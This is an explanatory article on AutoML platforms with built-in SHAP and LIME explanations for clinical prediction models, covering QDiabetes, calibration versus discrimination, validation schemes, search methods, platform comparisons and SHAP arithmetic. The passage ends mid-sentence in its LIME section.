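# AutoML platforms with built-in explanations for clinical prediction: what non-specialists can build and what validation costs

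## Clinical prediction models and the specialists who build them

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that turns facts about a patient into a probability. This can be the probability that the patient has a condition now (a diagnostic model) or that a later event will happen, such as a heart attack within ten years (a prognostic model). Doctors use these probabilities to decide whom to test, treat or watch more closely. Traditionally, clinicians supply the medical question and statisticians or data scientists build each model by hand.

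Automated machine learning (AutoML) software does much of the modelling by searching through algorithms and settings. Some AutoML platforms need little or no code and include plots from SHAP or LIME, two methods that attribute a model's output to the patient's individual characteristics. A doctor with a good question and a table of patient data could use one to build a model without waiting for a statistician. Whether the model would be any good, and whether the doctor could tell, depends on how much of the statistician's work the software does.

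### A ten-year diabetes score

British general practices use the QDiabetes score to estimate a person's chance of developing type 2 diabetes in the next ten years. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland (2017), in *Development and validation of QDiabetes-2018 risk prediction algorithm to estimate future risk*, rebuilt the score from the records of 1,457 English practices, and the simplest version needs no blood test.

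The score estimates the ten-year risk of a first recorded diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in adults aged 25 to 84 who do not already have diabetes. Because the outcome is a diagnosis in the practice's records, it misses people who have diabetes without knowing it. The prediction date was 1 January 2005 for patients long registered at a practice and a year after registration for those who joined later. The score can use only information already in the record on that date. The predictors include age, ethnicity, deprivation, body mass index, smoking, family history, several illnesses and drugs such as statins and corticosteroids.

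NICE's *Type 2 diabetes* (2012), a guideline from the body that advises the English health service, recommends using a computer-based risk score from routine records, then a blood test for people who score high. For QDiabetes, "high" means a ten-year risk of 5.6% or more. Clinicians then use the blood result to decide who gets a diagnosis, an intensive lifestyle programme or simple advice.

A 40-year-old white woman with a body mass index of 30 and a family history of diabetes has a predicted risk of 3.6%, so the score alone would not lead to a blood test. If she also has polycystic ovary syndrome, her risk is 5.0%, which is still below the threshold for a test. Adding diabetes in a past pregnancy raises it to 21.1%.

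### What the specialists do

*Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into 13 steps and recommends a team that knows the medicine, the statistics and the source data. The clinician knows which decision a model should support and what staff can measure in an ordinary appointment. The methodologist uses that knowledge to define a population, a date and an outcome that can be retrieved from a database. Together they should also consider whether to build a new model at all, since testing and adjusting a sound existing one may be better.

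Much of the difficulty in defining the outcome is statistical. Of the 8.2 million patients whose records produced the QDiabetes equations, only about a quarter had ten years of follow-up. The others had developed diabetes, died, moved away or joined too late. A yes/no column for diabetes would treat a patient who changed practice after three years as having remained free of diabetes for ten. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland used Cox regression, which counts each person only for as long as their records last. They also had to know the records well enough to separate the types of diabetes. They counted a diabetes code as type 2 unless the patient had received insulin before the age of 35.

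Clinicians propose predictors, and the statistician checks that each one would be available at the time of prediction and works out how many the dataset can support. Leaving out either one leads to worse models. *Balancing between A and I*, a paper on cancer prediction, describes modellers who used information about patients' second and third tumours to predict survival from the diagnosis of the first. That information isn't available at the first diagnosis, and using it inflated the model's performance. Clinicians who lead studies alone tend to choose a relevant question but develop the model too poorly for it to perform adequately.

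Practices had recorded body mass index for 79% of the QDiabetes patients, but fasting glucose for only 14.5%. Excluding every patient with a missing value would have discarded most of the data and left an unrepresentative sample, since doctors usually have a reason to order a test. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland instead used multiple imputation, filling each gap in body mass index, smoking and blood results five times with plausible values estimated from the rest of the record, and then combining the five analyses.

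Fitting the model requires judgement. The two researchers let risk follow a curve as age and weight rise, and let the effect of a predictor vary with age. In the version of the score that includes fasting glucose, statin use in men is associated with a 141% higher risk at age 35 but only a 15% higher risk at 65. They kept a new yes/no predictor if it shifted risk by more than about a tenth and passed a strict significance test, and they also applied clinical judgement. *Supporting long-term condition management*, a framework for building models from health records, also makes clinicians responsible at this stage for saying whether the outputs are biologically plausible.

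### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

A finished model needs testing on two separate qualities. The first, discrimination, is how well the model ranks people by risk. The usual measure is the AUROC, also called the C-statistic or, for outcomes that unfold over time, the C-index. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* defines the C-statistic as the probability that a patient who has the event received a higher predicted risk than a patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. At 0.83, the model gives the patient who has the event the higher risk in 83 of 100 such pairs. The basic QDiabetes score reached 0.834 in women and 0.814 in men.

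Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rate at which events occur. If 100 people each receive a predicted risk of 10%, about ten of them should have the event. QDiabetes was well but not perfectly calibrated, with an average predicted risk of 3.62% for women, of whom 4.21% developed diabetes.

The two qualities can come apart completely. Here are ten imaginary patients and a model's prediction for each.

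| Patient | Predicted risk | Developed diabetes | Predicted risk, halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | yes | 40% |
| B | 70% | yes | 35% |
| C | 50% | no | 25% |
| D | 45% | no | 22.5% |
| E | 40% | no | 20% |
| F | 35% | no | 17.5% |
| G | 30% | no | 15% |
| H | 20% | no | 10% |
| I | 20% | no | 10% |
| J | 10% | no | 5% |

Two people developed diabetes and eight did not, which makes 16 pairs of one person with diabetes and one without. In all 16, the person with diabetes has the higher prediction, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. But the predictions average 40%, twice the 20% of the group who developed diabetes. Halving every prediction corrects the average and leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the order stays the same. If a clinic treats everyone with a predicted risk of 30% or above, it will treat seven people using the original predictions and two using the halved ones.

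Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that other researchers had tested on 2 million British patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE's version of the Framingham score. But the Framingham version overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, against 110 for QRISK2, and caused a good deal of overtreatment. Calibration, which would reveal such overestimation, is the performance measure that machine-learning studies across medicine most often omit, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk scores in cardiac surgery.

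### Which patients to test on

Both measures also depend on which patients' data are used for testing. Testing a model on the same patients used to build it gives its apparent performance, which is usually too optimistic. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, repeatedly drew samples from a trial of trauma patients and built a model on each. The C-statistic was 0.815 on the full trial data, but the apparent C-statistic in small samples ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

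Modellers divide their data into three sets. They train candidate models on the first, use the second (the validation data) to choose among them, and set aside the third (the test data) until the choice is final. With 1,000 patients, a team might train on 600, compare candidates on 200 and test the chosen model on the last 200. Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, followed this scheme with an AI coding agent that built medical-imaging models from clinicians' plain-language requests. The agent could try up to 30 times to improve a model and kept a change only if it raised the score on the validation data. It never had access to the test data.

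Cross-validation makes fuller use of a small dataset by using every patient for both training and testing, in different rounds. With 1,000 patients split into ten groups, the team trains the model on 900 patients and tests it on the other 100, repeats this until every group has been used for testing, and averages the ten results. Bootstrapping similarly reuses the data. The team rebuilds the model on many random samples drawn with replacement from the same patients, then estimates how much the model's apparent performance, measured on the data used to build it, overstates its performance on new patients. If the apparent performance is 0.85 and the average overstatement is 0.04, the corrected estimate is 0.81.

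All of these are forms of internal validation, which estimates performance in patients like those in the development dataset. External validation tests the fixed model on patients from another dataset. In *Improving Short‐ and Long‐Term Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction*, Huang, Lopes and Britton (2026) did both. They trained a model on 4,502 British civil servants and tested it on another 1,929 from the same study, where the C-index at ten years was 0.79. They then applied it to 2,190 people from a separate study of ageing, who were on average 13 years older, and got a C-index of 0.80, which is reassuring. Collins and colleagues would still object to the random split, since it leaves fewer patients to learn from and too few to test on. The 1,929 civil servants included only 235 cases of diabetes, and the confidence interval for their C-index was 0.74 to 0.84.

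Machine-learning engineers use "validation data" to choose a model, whereas medical statisticians use "validation" to mean evaluating one. Collins and colleagues dislike the word because readers take "validated" as a sign of approval, when it may mean only that somebody tested the model, whatever the result. One good result also doesn't show that a model will work well in every clinic. The QDiabetes researchers held back 363 practices for testing and calculated that the C-statistic for women in a new practice could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.72 and 0.94.

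### Why clinicians want to do it themselves

People who can do all this are hard to hire. In *Automating Construction of Machine Learning Models With Clinical Big Data*, Luo, Stone and colleagues (2017) cited a forecast that the United States would be short of more than 140,000 data scientists by 2018, and noted that health systems were competing for them with wealthier companies. At the time, only 15% of hospitals used machine learning even for limited purposes. By 2024, about seven in ten American hospitals had predictive models in their record systems, many of them from the software vendor. *Data science and artificial intelligence in biology, health, and healthcare* (2025) still describes a national shortage of people with these skills, and adds that biostatisticians, informaticians and data engineers cannot do one another's jobs. Projects are also expensive. *Machine Learning in Health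 Care* (2019) gives the cost of a single tool for spotting patients at high risk of dialysis, from development to integration at one hospital, as $220,000.

In 2017, Luo and colleagues proposed automating the most repetitive part of building a model. A data scientist picks one of perhaps 40 algorithms, chooses its settings, trains it, checks its accuracy and starts again, often hundreds or thousands of times. Someone must also decide how to summarise repeated measurements, for example whether to use a patient's average weight or whether it kept rising over the past year. Their planned software, Auto-ML, would search through both sets of choices so that health researchers could build models "with minimal help from data scientists". They planned to test it on seven benchmark problems and two new ones, and to finish around 2022. They also thought a recent method had answered the old complaint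 that models are black boxes, because it could automatically explain any model's classifications.

The proposal was narrower than that ambition suggests. It left data cleaning to other staff. It also acknowledged that a model that is accurate in one health system often performs poorly in another, and treated this mainly as a reason to make rebuilding cheap. Software can do that, but someone still has to notice that the old model has failed.

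Cost is only part of the motive. Zhao and colleagues describe long rounds of discussion between clinicians and engineers that may still produce a model that doesn't meet the clinical need. Their experiments also provide a good reason to put clinicians in charge. A model for detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays can learn to look for the chest drain, the tube that doctors insert as treatment. It then detects patients who have already been treated and need its help least. When the agent used clinicians' practical knowledge of this problem, the statistically adjusted correlation between the model's output and the presence of a drain fell from 0.53 to 0.07.

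Collins and colleagues count more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, more than 300 for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for covid-19, yet very few models of any kind are in routine use. They attribute this to small samples, overfitting (fitting a model to the quirks of one dataset), incomplete reporting and the lack of any clear link to a decision. A shortage of models is evidently not the reason. Making models easier to build helps if the new ones are better or more closely tied to a real decision, but it could also just produce more models that go unused.

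### Three meanings of "usable"

Claims that AutoML makes model building usable by non-specialists tend to run together three abilities that need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that a doctor can upload the table, mark the outcome column and get a working risk calculator without help. Watching a few doctors try would settle whether they can.

A prediction model is sound if its predicted risks remain accurate in new patients. User satisfaction is not evidence of this. With good default settings, someone who understands none of them might still produce a sound model. A doctor who makes no mistake with the software could still ruin a diabetes model by leaving in a column of metformin prescriptions that began after the diagnosis.

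Judging whether a model is fit for patients includes recognizing when nobody should use it. In the example of the ten patients above, the doctor would have to notice that the risks are twice as high as they should be, even though the AUROC is 1. This doesn't require knowing how to build a model, and some clinicians who have never trained one can surely do it. Outside medicine, non-specialists seem to struggle with this kind of judgment. *Automated machine learning to foster AI development processes* (Polzer and Thalmann, 2026), a study based on interviews with 14 AI experts from industry, consulting and research, cites earlier work reporting that staff without technical training can build prototypes with no-code tools but have serious difficulty assessing their quality.

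All six clinicians who tried Zhao and colleagues' coding agent found communication with it efficient and agreed that it understood their clinical goals. They also said that models built this way need extensive external testing before clinical use. The researchers recorded these opinions in a questionnaire but did not check whether the clinicians could interpret the results of such testing.

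## What an AutoML platform does with a table of patients

AutoML software starts from a table with one row per patient and one column per fact, such as age or blood pressure. The user chooses which column to predict. The software then fills in missing values, transforms the variables, fits many models and keeps the best one or a blend of the best few. Engineers call this sequence, from raw table to prediction, a pipeline.

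AutoPrognosis 2.0 is a convenient example because it covers every stage and was built for medicine. Imrie, Cebere and colleagues (2023) presented it as free software that clinicians could use to build diagnostic and prognostic models without much technical expertise.

### Filling gaps and preparing variables

Most algorithms need a complete table, so the platform first fills in missing values, a step called imputation. The crudest method fills every gap with the column's average. AutoPrognosis includes eight common methods and recommends a more elaborate one, HyperImpute. To fill in a missing body mass index, HyperImpute predicts it from the rest of the patient's row, using a small automated search to choose the type of prediction model for each column. It goes through the table repeatedly because better guesses in one column improve the guesses in others.

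Next, the software converts the variables into a form the algorithms can use. Some algorithms compare patients by how far apart their values are. Differences in platelet count, which might be 250,000, would then outweigh differences in age, which might be 60, so the software rescales both to a similar range. It can also condense overlapping columns, such as weight, waist size and body mass index, into fewer. AutoPrognosis chooses among six scaling methods and five condensing methods. Some packages also create new columns by combining existing ones. AutoGluon, a Python package that originated at Amazon, does this in its 2026 release, *Version 1.6.0*.

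### Choosing an algorithm and its settings

AutoPrognosis offers 22 algorithms for predicting yes/no outcomes. Most have hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the smallest number of patients allowed in a branch of a decision tree. AutoPrognosis adjusts 11 for XGBoost, a popular algorithm that combines many small trees. Trying every combination of just three values for each would mean training 177,147 models. The algorithm and its settings also have to be chosen together, because an algorithm that performs badly with its default settings may perform best with different ones.

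Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, named this the combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation problem, or CASH. They had non-specialists in mind, many of whom picked an algorithm by reputation and left its settings alone. In their notation, the task is to find

$$A^{*}_{\lambda^{*}} \in \operatorname*{argmin}_{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\; \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}} \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\left(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

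Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of available algorithms, and $\Lambda^{(j)}$ is the set of possible settings for algorithm $j$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures a model's error, such as the share of patients it misclassifies. The formula averages this loss over $k$ rounds of cross-validation, and "argmin" means the algorithm and settings with the smallest average loss.

Thornton and colleagues treated the choice of algorithm as a top-level setting that controls which other settings apply. Choosing "decision tree", for example, switches on only the settings for decision trees. A tuning method can then search for the algorithm and its settings together. Their search covered 39 algorithms.

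Every quantity in the formula comes from the user's own table, so the search offers internal validation at most.

### Bayesian optimisation

Testing a single candidate means training it $k$ times, so the software can't afford to try many bad ones. Bayesian optimisation, the default search method in AutoPrognosis, uses the results so far to decide what to try next:

1. The software tests some pipelines and records the loss of each.
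2. It fits a second, much cheaper model to those records. This surrogate model predicts the loss of any untried pipeline, along with the uncertainty of the prediction.
3. It picks the untried pipeline with the largest expected improvement over the best so far.
4. It trains and tests that pipeline, adds the result to the records and updates the surrogate.
5. It returns to step 3 until the time runs out, then keeps the pipeline with the lowest loss.

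Expected improvement is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the current best, counting a failure to beat it as zero. If $c_{\min}$ is the lowest loss so far, and the surrogate predicts a loss of $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ for a candidate, then

$$\text{EI} = \sigma\left[u\,\Phi(u) + \varphi(u)\right], \qquad u = \frac{c_{\min} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal curve.

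Suppose the best pipeline so far misclassifies 20% of patients. The surrogate predicts an error of 19% for pipeline X, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and 21% for pipeline Y, with a standard deviation of four points. X will almost certainly be a little better than the current best, while Y will probably be worse but could be much better. The expected improvement is 1.00 points for X and 1.15 for Y, so the software tries Y.

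Because a surrogate can be wrong, particularly early in the search, one of Auto-WEKA's two search methods picks every second candidate at random. The method also saves time by testing a new candidate on one cross-validation fold at a time and dropping it as soon as it falls behind the current best.

### Hyperband and other bandit methods

Bandit methods are named after slot machines. A gambler at a row of machines has to divide a limited number of coins between finding out which one pays best and playing it. In a model search, the machines are candidate pipelines and the coins are computing time.

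*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) builds on successive halving, which trains many candidates with little computation, for instance on a small sample of patients, then discards the worst and gives the rest more data. Starting with many candidates leaves so little data for each that the method may discard a good one too early, but a small set may not include a good one. Hyperband avoids having to choose a single starting number by running successive halving several times, in runs called brackets, each with a different number of candidates.

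The table below shows the brackets for 8,100 patients under the default rule of keeping the best third. Each cell gives the number of pipelines and the number of patients used to train each one.

| Round | Bracket 1 | Bracket 2 | Bracket 3 | Bracket 4 | Bracket 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 on 100 | 27 on 300 | 9 on 900 | 6 on 2,700 | 5 on 8,100 |
| 2 | 27 on 300 | 9 on 900 | 3 on 2,700 | 2 on 8,100 | |
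| 3 | 9 on 900 | 3 on 2,700 | 1 on 8,100 | | |
| 4 | 3 on 2,700 | 1 on 8,100 | | | |
| 5 | 1 on 8,100 | | | | |

The last bracket is plain random search, which protects against misleading early results. Hyperband starts 128 pipelines in total. Training all of them on every patient would take about six times as much work, assuming the work grows in proportion to the number of patients.

Early results on medical data could well be misleading. If 4% of patients develop diabetes, as in the QDiabetes records for women, a sample of 100 contains about four cases, which is very few for a model to learn from.

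Li and colleagues found Hyperband five to 30 times faster than popular Bayesian methods on deep-learning and kernel problems, where training is slow. There is less time to save on ordinary tables. The researchers also ran an existing AutoML framework on 117 datasets, and could identify only 21 for which cutting the data to an eighth made training at least three times faster. Hyperband also picks its candidates at random, without using the results of earlier ones, so Bayesian optimisation can overtake it in longer runs, as noted in *DEHB* (2021), a paper on a successor method.

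*Efficient Automatic CASH via Rising Bandits* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) combines the two approaches. It uses Bayesian optimisation to tune each algorithm's settings separately, and a bandit method, which treats each algorithm as a slot machine, to choose which algorithms get more time.

Some of this searching has recently become unnecessary. AutoGluon 1.6 relies heavily on neural networks that were already trained on other tables and need little tuning for a new one. On a benchmark of 51 prediction tasks, its recommended preset trained in 137 seconds, down from 3,758 in the previous version, and ranked higher. The preset needs a graphics processor, which a hospital desktop may not have.

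### Blending, explaining and sharing the model

The search produces many trained models, and the best few often make different mistakes. AutoPrognosis combines these models into an ensemble. The simplest kind is a weighted average. For example, if three models predict risks of 8%, 12% and 5% for a patient, and their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the final risk is 8.6%. The other kind, stacking, trains another model to combine the predictions.

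Users usually can't read a blended model directly. A clinician can inspect a Cox regression, which has one coefficient per term, but an ensemble may contain thousands of decision trees. The platform therefore adds post-hoc explanations, which separate methods produce after the model is fitted. AutoPrognosis includes SHAP and LIME. It can also show similar patients from the data, or search for a compact equation that approximates the model. The equation is useful because some medical bodies, such as the American Joint Committee on Cancer, require an explicit risk formula.

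Finally, AutoPrognosis can use Streamlit, an open-source package, to turn the model into a web page where a clinician enters a patient's values and sees the predicted risk. Imrie and colleagues call these pages demonstrators and acknowledge that full clinical deployment may need additional systems, for example to satisfy regulators.

### Comparing the platforms

The best-known free tools are Python packages, which most clinicians can't use. AutoPrognosis requires only basic familiarity with Python or R, but users still need to be able to install a package, load a file and understand an error message.

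In *AutoBioLearn*, Moreira, Kuniyoshi and colleagues compare several alternatives with their own package, so they aren't neutral judges. They report that TPOT, which uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for pipelines, offers no explanations and doesn't fully automate data preparation. They fault H2O AutoML, which works from Python or R, for not averaging SHAP results over repeated runs, since the ranking of variables can change from one run to the next. JADBio is a no-code platform for biomedical data that is strong on selecting variables and corrects its performance estimates for the optimism introduced by picking the best of many models, but they find its explanations limited, without SHAP.

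The large cloud companies sell no-code products for general business use. In Amazon's SageMaker Canvas, the user imports a table, picks the target column and chooses a quick build, which takes 2 to 20 minutes, or a standard build, which takes two to four hours. Canvas fills in missing values, builds up to 250 models and selects the best, according to Amazon's *How custom models work*. A standard build for a yes/no outcome needs as few as 250 rows. If 4% of those 250 patients had the event, Canvas would be choosing among as many as 250 models based on only ten cases.

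Canvas then shows each column's weight in the predictions as a percentage, as AWS's *Evaluate your model's performance* explains. These percentages describe the model as a whole and don't explain an individual patient's result. A related tool, Autopilot, plots SHAP values aggregated across the dataset, according to AWS's *View model details*.

On 30 July 2026, AWS closed SageMaker Clarify, its SHAP service, to new customers, so those who want more than Canvas offers now have to write code. AWS recommends the open-source SHAP library, a Python package, instead (*Clarify availability change*). Canvas is unaffected (Classmethod, *Here is a summary of AWS service terminations and maintenance mode transitions*, 2026), and existing customers can keep using Clarify. But a hospital that chooses a platform for its built-in explanations can't count on the vendor to keep offering them.

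Google and Microsoft also sell AutoML, through Vertex AI and Azure. Dataiku, a commercial platform with a visual interface, computes SHAP-style importance for most models during training, according to Dataiku's *Prediction Results*. It sometimes skips this step by default to save time.

Newer platforms add a chat assistant based on a large language model. An early one was Aliro, a web tool for biomedical researchers that *Bridging AutoML and LLMs* describes as combining automated modelling with a conversational interface. *An Interactive AutoML and LLM-Based Platform for Medical Data Analysis* (Francois, Rivero and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser interface for AutoGluon, with SHAP plots and an assistant that explains them. The user uploads a file, removes unwanted columns, chooses how to handle missing values, marks the target and sets a time limit. The software passes a summary of the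 results, including the performance measures and the importance of each variable, to the assistant so that it can answer questions about this particular model. Training runs on the user's computer, so the patient table stays there, but the summary goes to an outside company's language model.

A chat window makes it easier to ask questions, but users still have to know what to ask. Francois and colleagues describe a "circular dependency" in earlier systems of this kind, where users must already know what classification or an evaluation metric is to phrase a useful request. Some developers are trying to automate the choice of research question too. *A No-Code Predictive Analytics Platform for Public Health Research* (Cygu, Kiragga and Deak, 2026) describes a platform with a language model that proposes questions for a dataset. At a workshop in Uganda, 21 participants from six African institutions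 applied the platform to 14 problems, including predicting stroke outcomes.

| Tool | What the user needs | Explanations included |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPrognosis 2.0 | Basic Python or R | SHAP, LIME, similar patients, risk equation |
| AutoGluon 1.6 | Python | Overall importance of each variable |
| H2O AutoML | Python or R | SHAP, not averaged over runs |
| TPOT | Python | None |
| SageMaker Canvas | No code | Percentage weight for each column |
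| Dataiku | No code for standard models | SHAP-style importance for most models |
| JADBio | No code | Limited, without SHAP |
| Platform by Francois and colleagues | No code once it is installed | SHAP plots and a chat assistant |

### What the search added to a diabetes score

Imrie and colleagues demonstrated AutoPrognosis on UK Biobank, a study that enrolled half a million people in Britain between 2006 and 2010. They took participants aged 40 or over with no history of diabetes and used 109 variables to predict who would be diagnosed with it within ten years. They filled in the missing values five times and ran three-fold cross-validation on each of the five resulting datasets.

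The resulting model had a C-index of 0.888, compared with 0.839 for QDiabetes Model C, the best existing score. Model C is the version of QDiabetes that includes HbA1c, a blood test reflecting average sugar levels over the previous few months. A gain of 0.049 is large for a field in which researchers often debate differences in the third decimal place. But Imrie and colleagues also fitted ordinary Cox regressions to the same data, and those show where the gain came from.

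| Model | Variables | C-index | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| QDiabetes Model C, as published | 17 | 0.839 | |
| Cox regression, refitted in UK Biobank | the same 17 | 0.858 | 0.019 |
| Cox regression | all 109 | 0.883 | 0.025 |
| AutoPrognosis | all 109 | 0.888 | 0.005 |

Refitting accounts for almost two-fifths of the gain, and the extra variables account for about half. The published QDiabetes score was at a disadvantage because researchers had derived its equations from general practice records, while UK Biobank's follow-up came from hospital records. UK Biobank was also an external test for the published score, whereas the other models were trained on some of its participants and tested on others.

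The automated search contributed the last tenth of the gain. In 1,000 pairs of patients, AutoPrognosis would put about five more in the right order than Cox regression would. The 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, at 0.873 to 0.893 for Cox regression and 0.881 to 0.895 for AutoPrognosis. Imrie and colleagues call this difference significant, but the test they report compares AutoPrognosis with the existing scores and the Cox models that used fewer variables. The difference may still be real, since overlapping intervals don't rule that out, but it is too small to justify replacing a readable regression with an ensemble.

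They also reported the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 for an event and 0 for none. Lower is better. It was 0.005 for QDiabetes Model C and 0.002 for AutoPrognosis, but it was also 0.002 for every refitted model, including a six-variable Cox regression with a C-index of only 0.774. When an outcome is rare, the Brier score is close to zero for almost any sensible model, and three decimal places are too few to distinguish them. The score also mixes calibration with discrimination, so it is a poor substitute for comparing predicted and observed risks directly.

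The software can still be useful. Imrie and colleagues were not trying to build the best possible diabetes score, and their package makes the comparison with Cox regression easy to run. Using it, they also found that most of the benefit of the 109 variables came from the first 35, which matters to a clinic that would have to collect them. A careful user could learn from these results that the simpler model is good enough. Imrie and colleagues call for external validation before anyone uses the score in a different population.

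### What the platform leaves to the user

AutoPrognosis takes over once a clinician has settled on a group of patients and an outcome. Imrie and colleagues say that much of the responsibility for study design and data preparation stays with that clinician, and the no-code products leave the same decisions open:

- The cohort. Someone has to decide which patients belong in the table and whether they resemble the ones the model will be used on. If one patient has several rows, for instance one per admission, the user of AutoGluon 1.6 must declare it so that the software keeps them together when it splits the data.
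- The outcome, including the time horizon and the records that count as proof. A hospital diagnosis of diabetes within ten years is a different target from a diagnosis in general practice.
- The moment of prediction. In Amazon's Canvas tutorial, AWS's *Generate Machine Learning Predictions Without Writing Code*, the second most predictive column in a table of shipments records whether the delivery arrived on time. Nobody could know that when making the prediction, and the user has to notice it and remove the column.
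- The candidate variables. For UK Biobank, the researchers chose 109 after talking to clinicians and considering what clinics usually have available. The software can rank columns, but it can't suggest a blood test that nobody recorded.
- The intended use. A score for deciding who gets a cheap blood test can tolerate more false alarms than one for deciding who gets a drug with serious side effects. Canvas lets the user choose which measure to optimise, and accuracy is a poor choice for a rare disease: if 4% of patients develop diabetes, a model that predicts "no" for everyone is 96% accurate.

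## What SHAP and LIME calculate

SHAP and LIME each turn a single prediction into a list of numbers, one per variable, which a platform draws as coloured bars. *Towards transparent diabetes prediction* (Hasan, Dattana and colleagues, 2024) applied both methods to a diabetes model built with AutoGluon and called the predictions "transparent and actionable". Whether a doctor can act on the bars depends on what the numbers measure. The arithmetic that produces them is short enough to do by hand.

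### Sharing out a risk of 35%

For example, a model might predict diabetes from two yes/no facts, a high HbA1c and a high body mass index (BMI). It gives a risk of 5% to people with neither, 20% to those with only a high HbA1c, 10% to those with only a high BMI and 35% to those with both. The risk with both is 30 percentage points higher than with neither. A high HbA1c accounts for 15 of those points if it is added first and 25 if it is added after a high BMI.

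| Order | HbA1c adds | BMI adds |
|---|---|---|
| HbA1c, then BMI | 15 (from 5 to 20) | 15 (from 20 to 35) |
| BMI, then HbA1c | 25 (from 10 to 35) | 5 (from 5 to 10) |
| Average | 20 | 10 |

SHAP uses the average, so HbA1c gets 20 points and BMI gets 10, which add up to the full difference. Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953 as a way for the players in a cooperative game to divide their winnings. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP by treating the variables as the players and the prediction as the winnings. With $M$ variables in a set $F$, variable $i$ gets

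$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the model's average prediction given only the values of the variables in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the variables in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. With two variables, the fraction is always one half, which gives the table above.

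Lundberg and Lee showed that only this formula meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction, a missing input must have a contribution of zero, and a variable's SHAP value must not fall if the model changes so that the variable contributes more in every combination. Much of SHAP's authority comes from this uniqueness. But the proof does not specify $v$, and each choice of $v$ gives a different unique set of contributions.

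### The baseline and the missing values

Most fitted models can't calculate a risk when a patient's BMI is missing, so SHAP software fills in the BMIs of other patients and averages the predictions. When every variable is unknown, the result is the average prediction for a background population, often a sample of the training data. SHAP uses this average as the baseline for all the contributions.

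Changing the background population changes the contributions, even for the same patient and the same model:

| Background population | Baseline | HbA1c | BMI | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with neither risk factor | 5% | +20 | +10 | 35% |
| Half have a high HbA1c and, independently, half a high BMI | 17.5% | +11.25 | +6.25 | 35% |
| A clinic where all have a high HbA1c and half a high BMI | 27.5% | 0 | +7.5 | 35% |

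In the clinic, HbA1c gets an attribution of zero because a high value doesn't set this patient apart from the others. All three rows are correct. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

The exact formula requires a value of $v$ for every subset of variables. The 17 predictors in QDiabetes Model C have 131,072 subsets, and the 109 variables in the UK Biobank model have more than $10^{32}$, so software has to use a shortcut.

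KernelSHAP works with any model. It picks some subsets, keeps the patient's own values for the variables in each one, fills in the rest from the background population and records the average prediction. It then fits a linear regression to these records, with a 1 for each variable it kept and a 0 for each it replaced. The coefficients estimate the Shapley values, provided each subset gets the weight

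$$\pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

With ten variables, a subset of one or nine gets 70 times the weight of a subset of five. Because the software usually tries only a random selection of subsets, a second run can give different values. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that this kind of sampling can introduce large variance.

TreeSHAP avoids sampling but works only for models made of decision trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) describes how the algorithm tracks the share of all subsets that would end up in each leaf. Where a tree splits on an unknown variable, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the number of training patients who took it. According to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), computing time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and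 the square of the depth, instead of doubling with every extra variable. A second version of TreeSHAP fills in unknown values from a background population, so two analysts who both report "TreeSHAP" may have calculated different things.

Studies that compare several algorithms often mix exact and approximate SHAP methods. *Evaluating clinical and neuroimaging predictors for cognitive-behavioral therapy outcome in obsessive-compulsive disorder* used exact SHAP values for boosted trees and a kernel approximation for a support vector machine, which has no such exact solution. An AutoML search compares equally varied algorithms, so a difference between two models' feature importances may come partly from the explanation method.

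### Reading the plots

A waterfall plot shows how the SHAP values add up to one patient's prediction. For the patient above, it would start at the 5% baseline, rise by 20 percentage points for HbA1c and 10 for BMI, and end at 35%. A summary plot, or beeswarm, covers the whole dataset. Each row is a variable and each dot is a patient, placed left or right according to the SHAP value and coloured by whether the patient's measurement is high or low. The bar chart of "most important variables" ranks them by their average SHAP value, ignoring plus and minus signs.

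Many tools plot contributions in log-odds, the scale on which logistic regression adds up its effects, so the units need checking. In the worked example, the contributions of 1.57 for HbA1c and 0.76 for BMI are in log-odds, not percentages.

### LIME's straight line

LIME is a year older than SHAP. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed explaining a complex model near one patient with a much simpler one, usually a linear formula with a few variables. The software looks for

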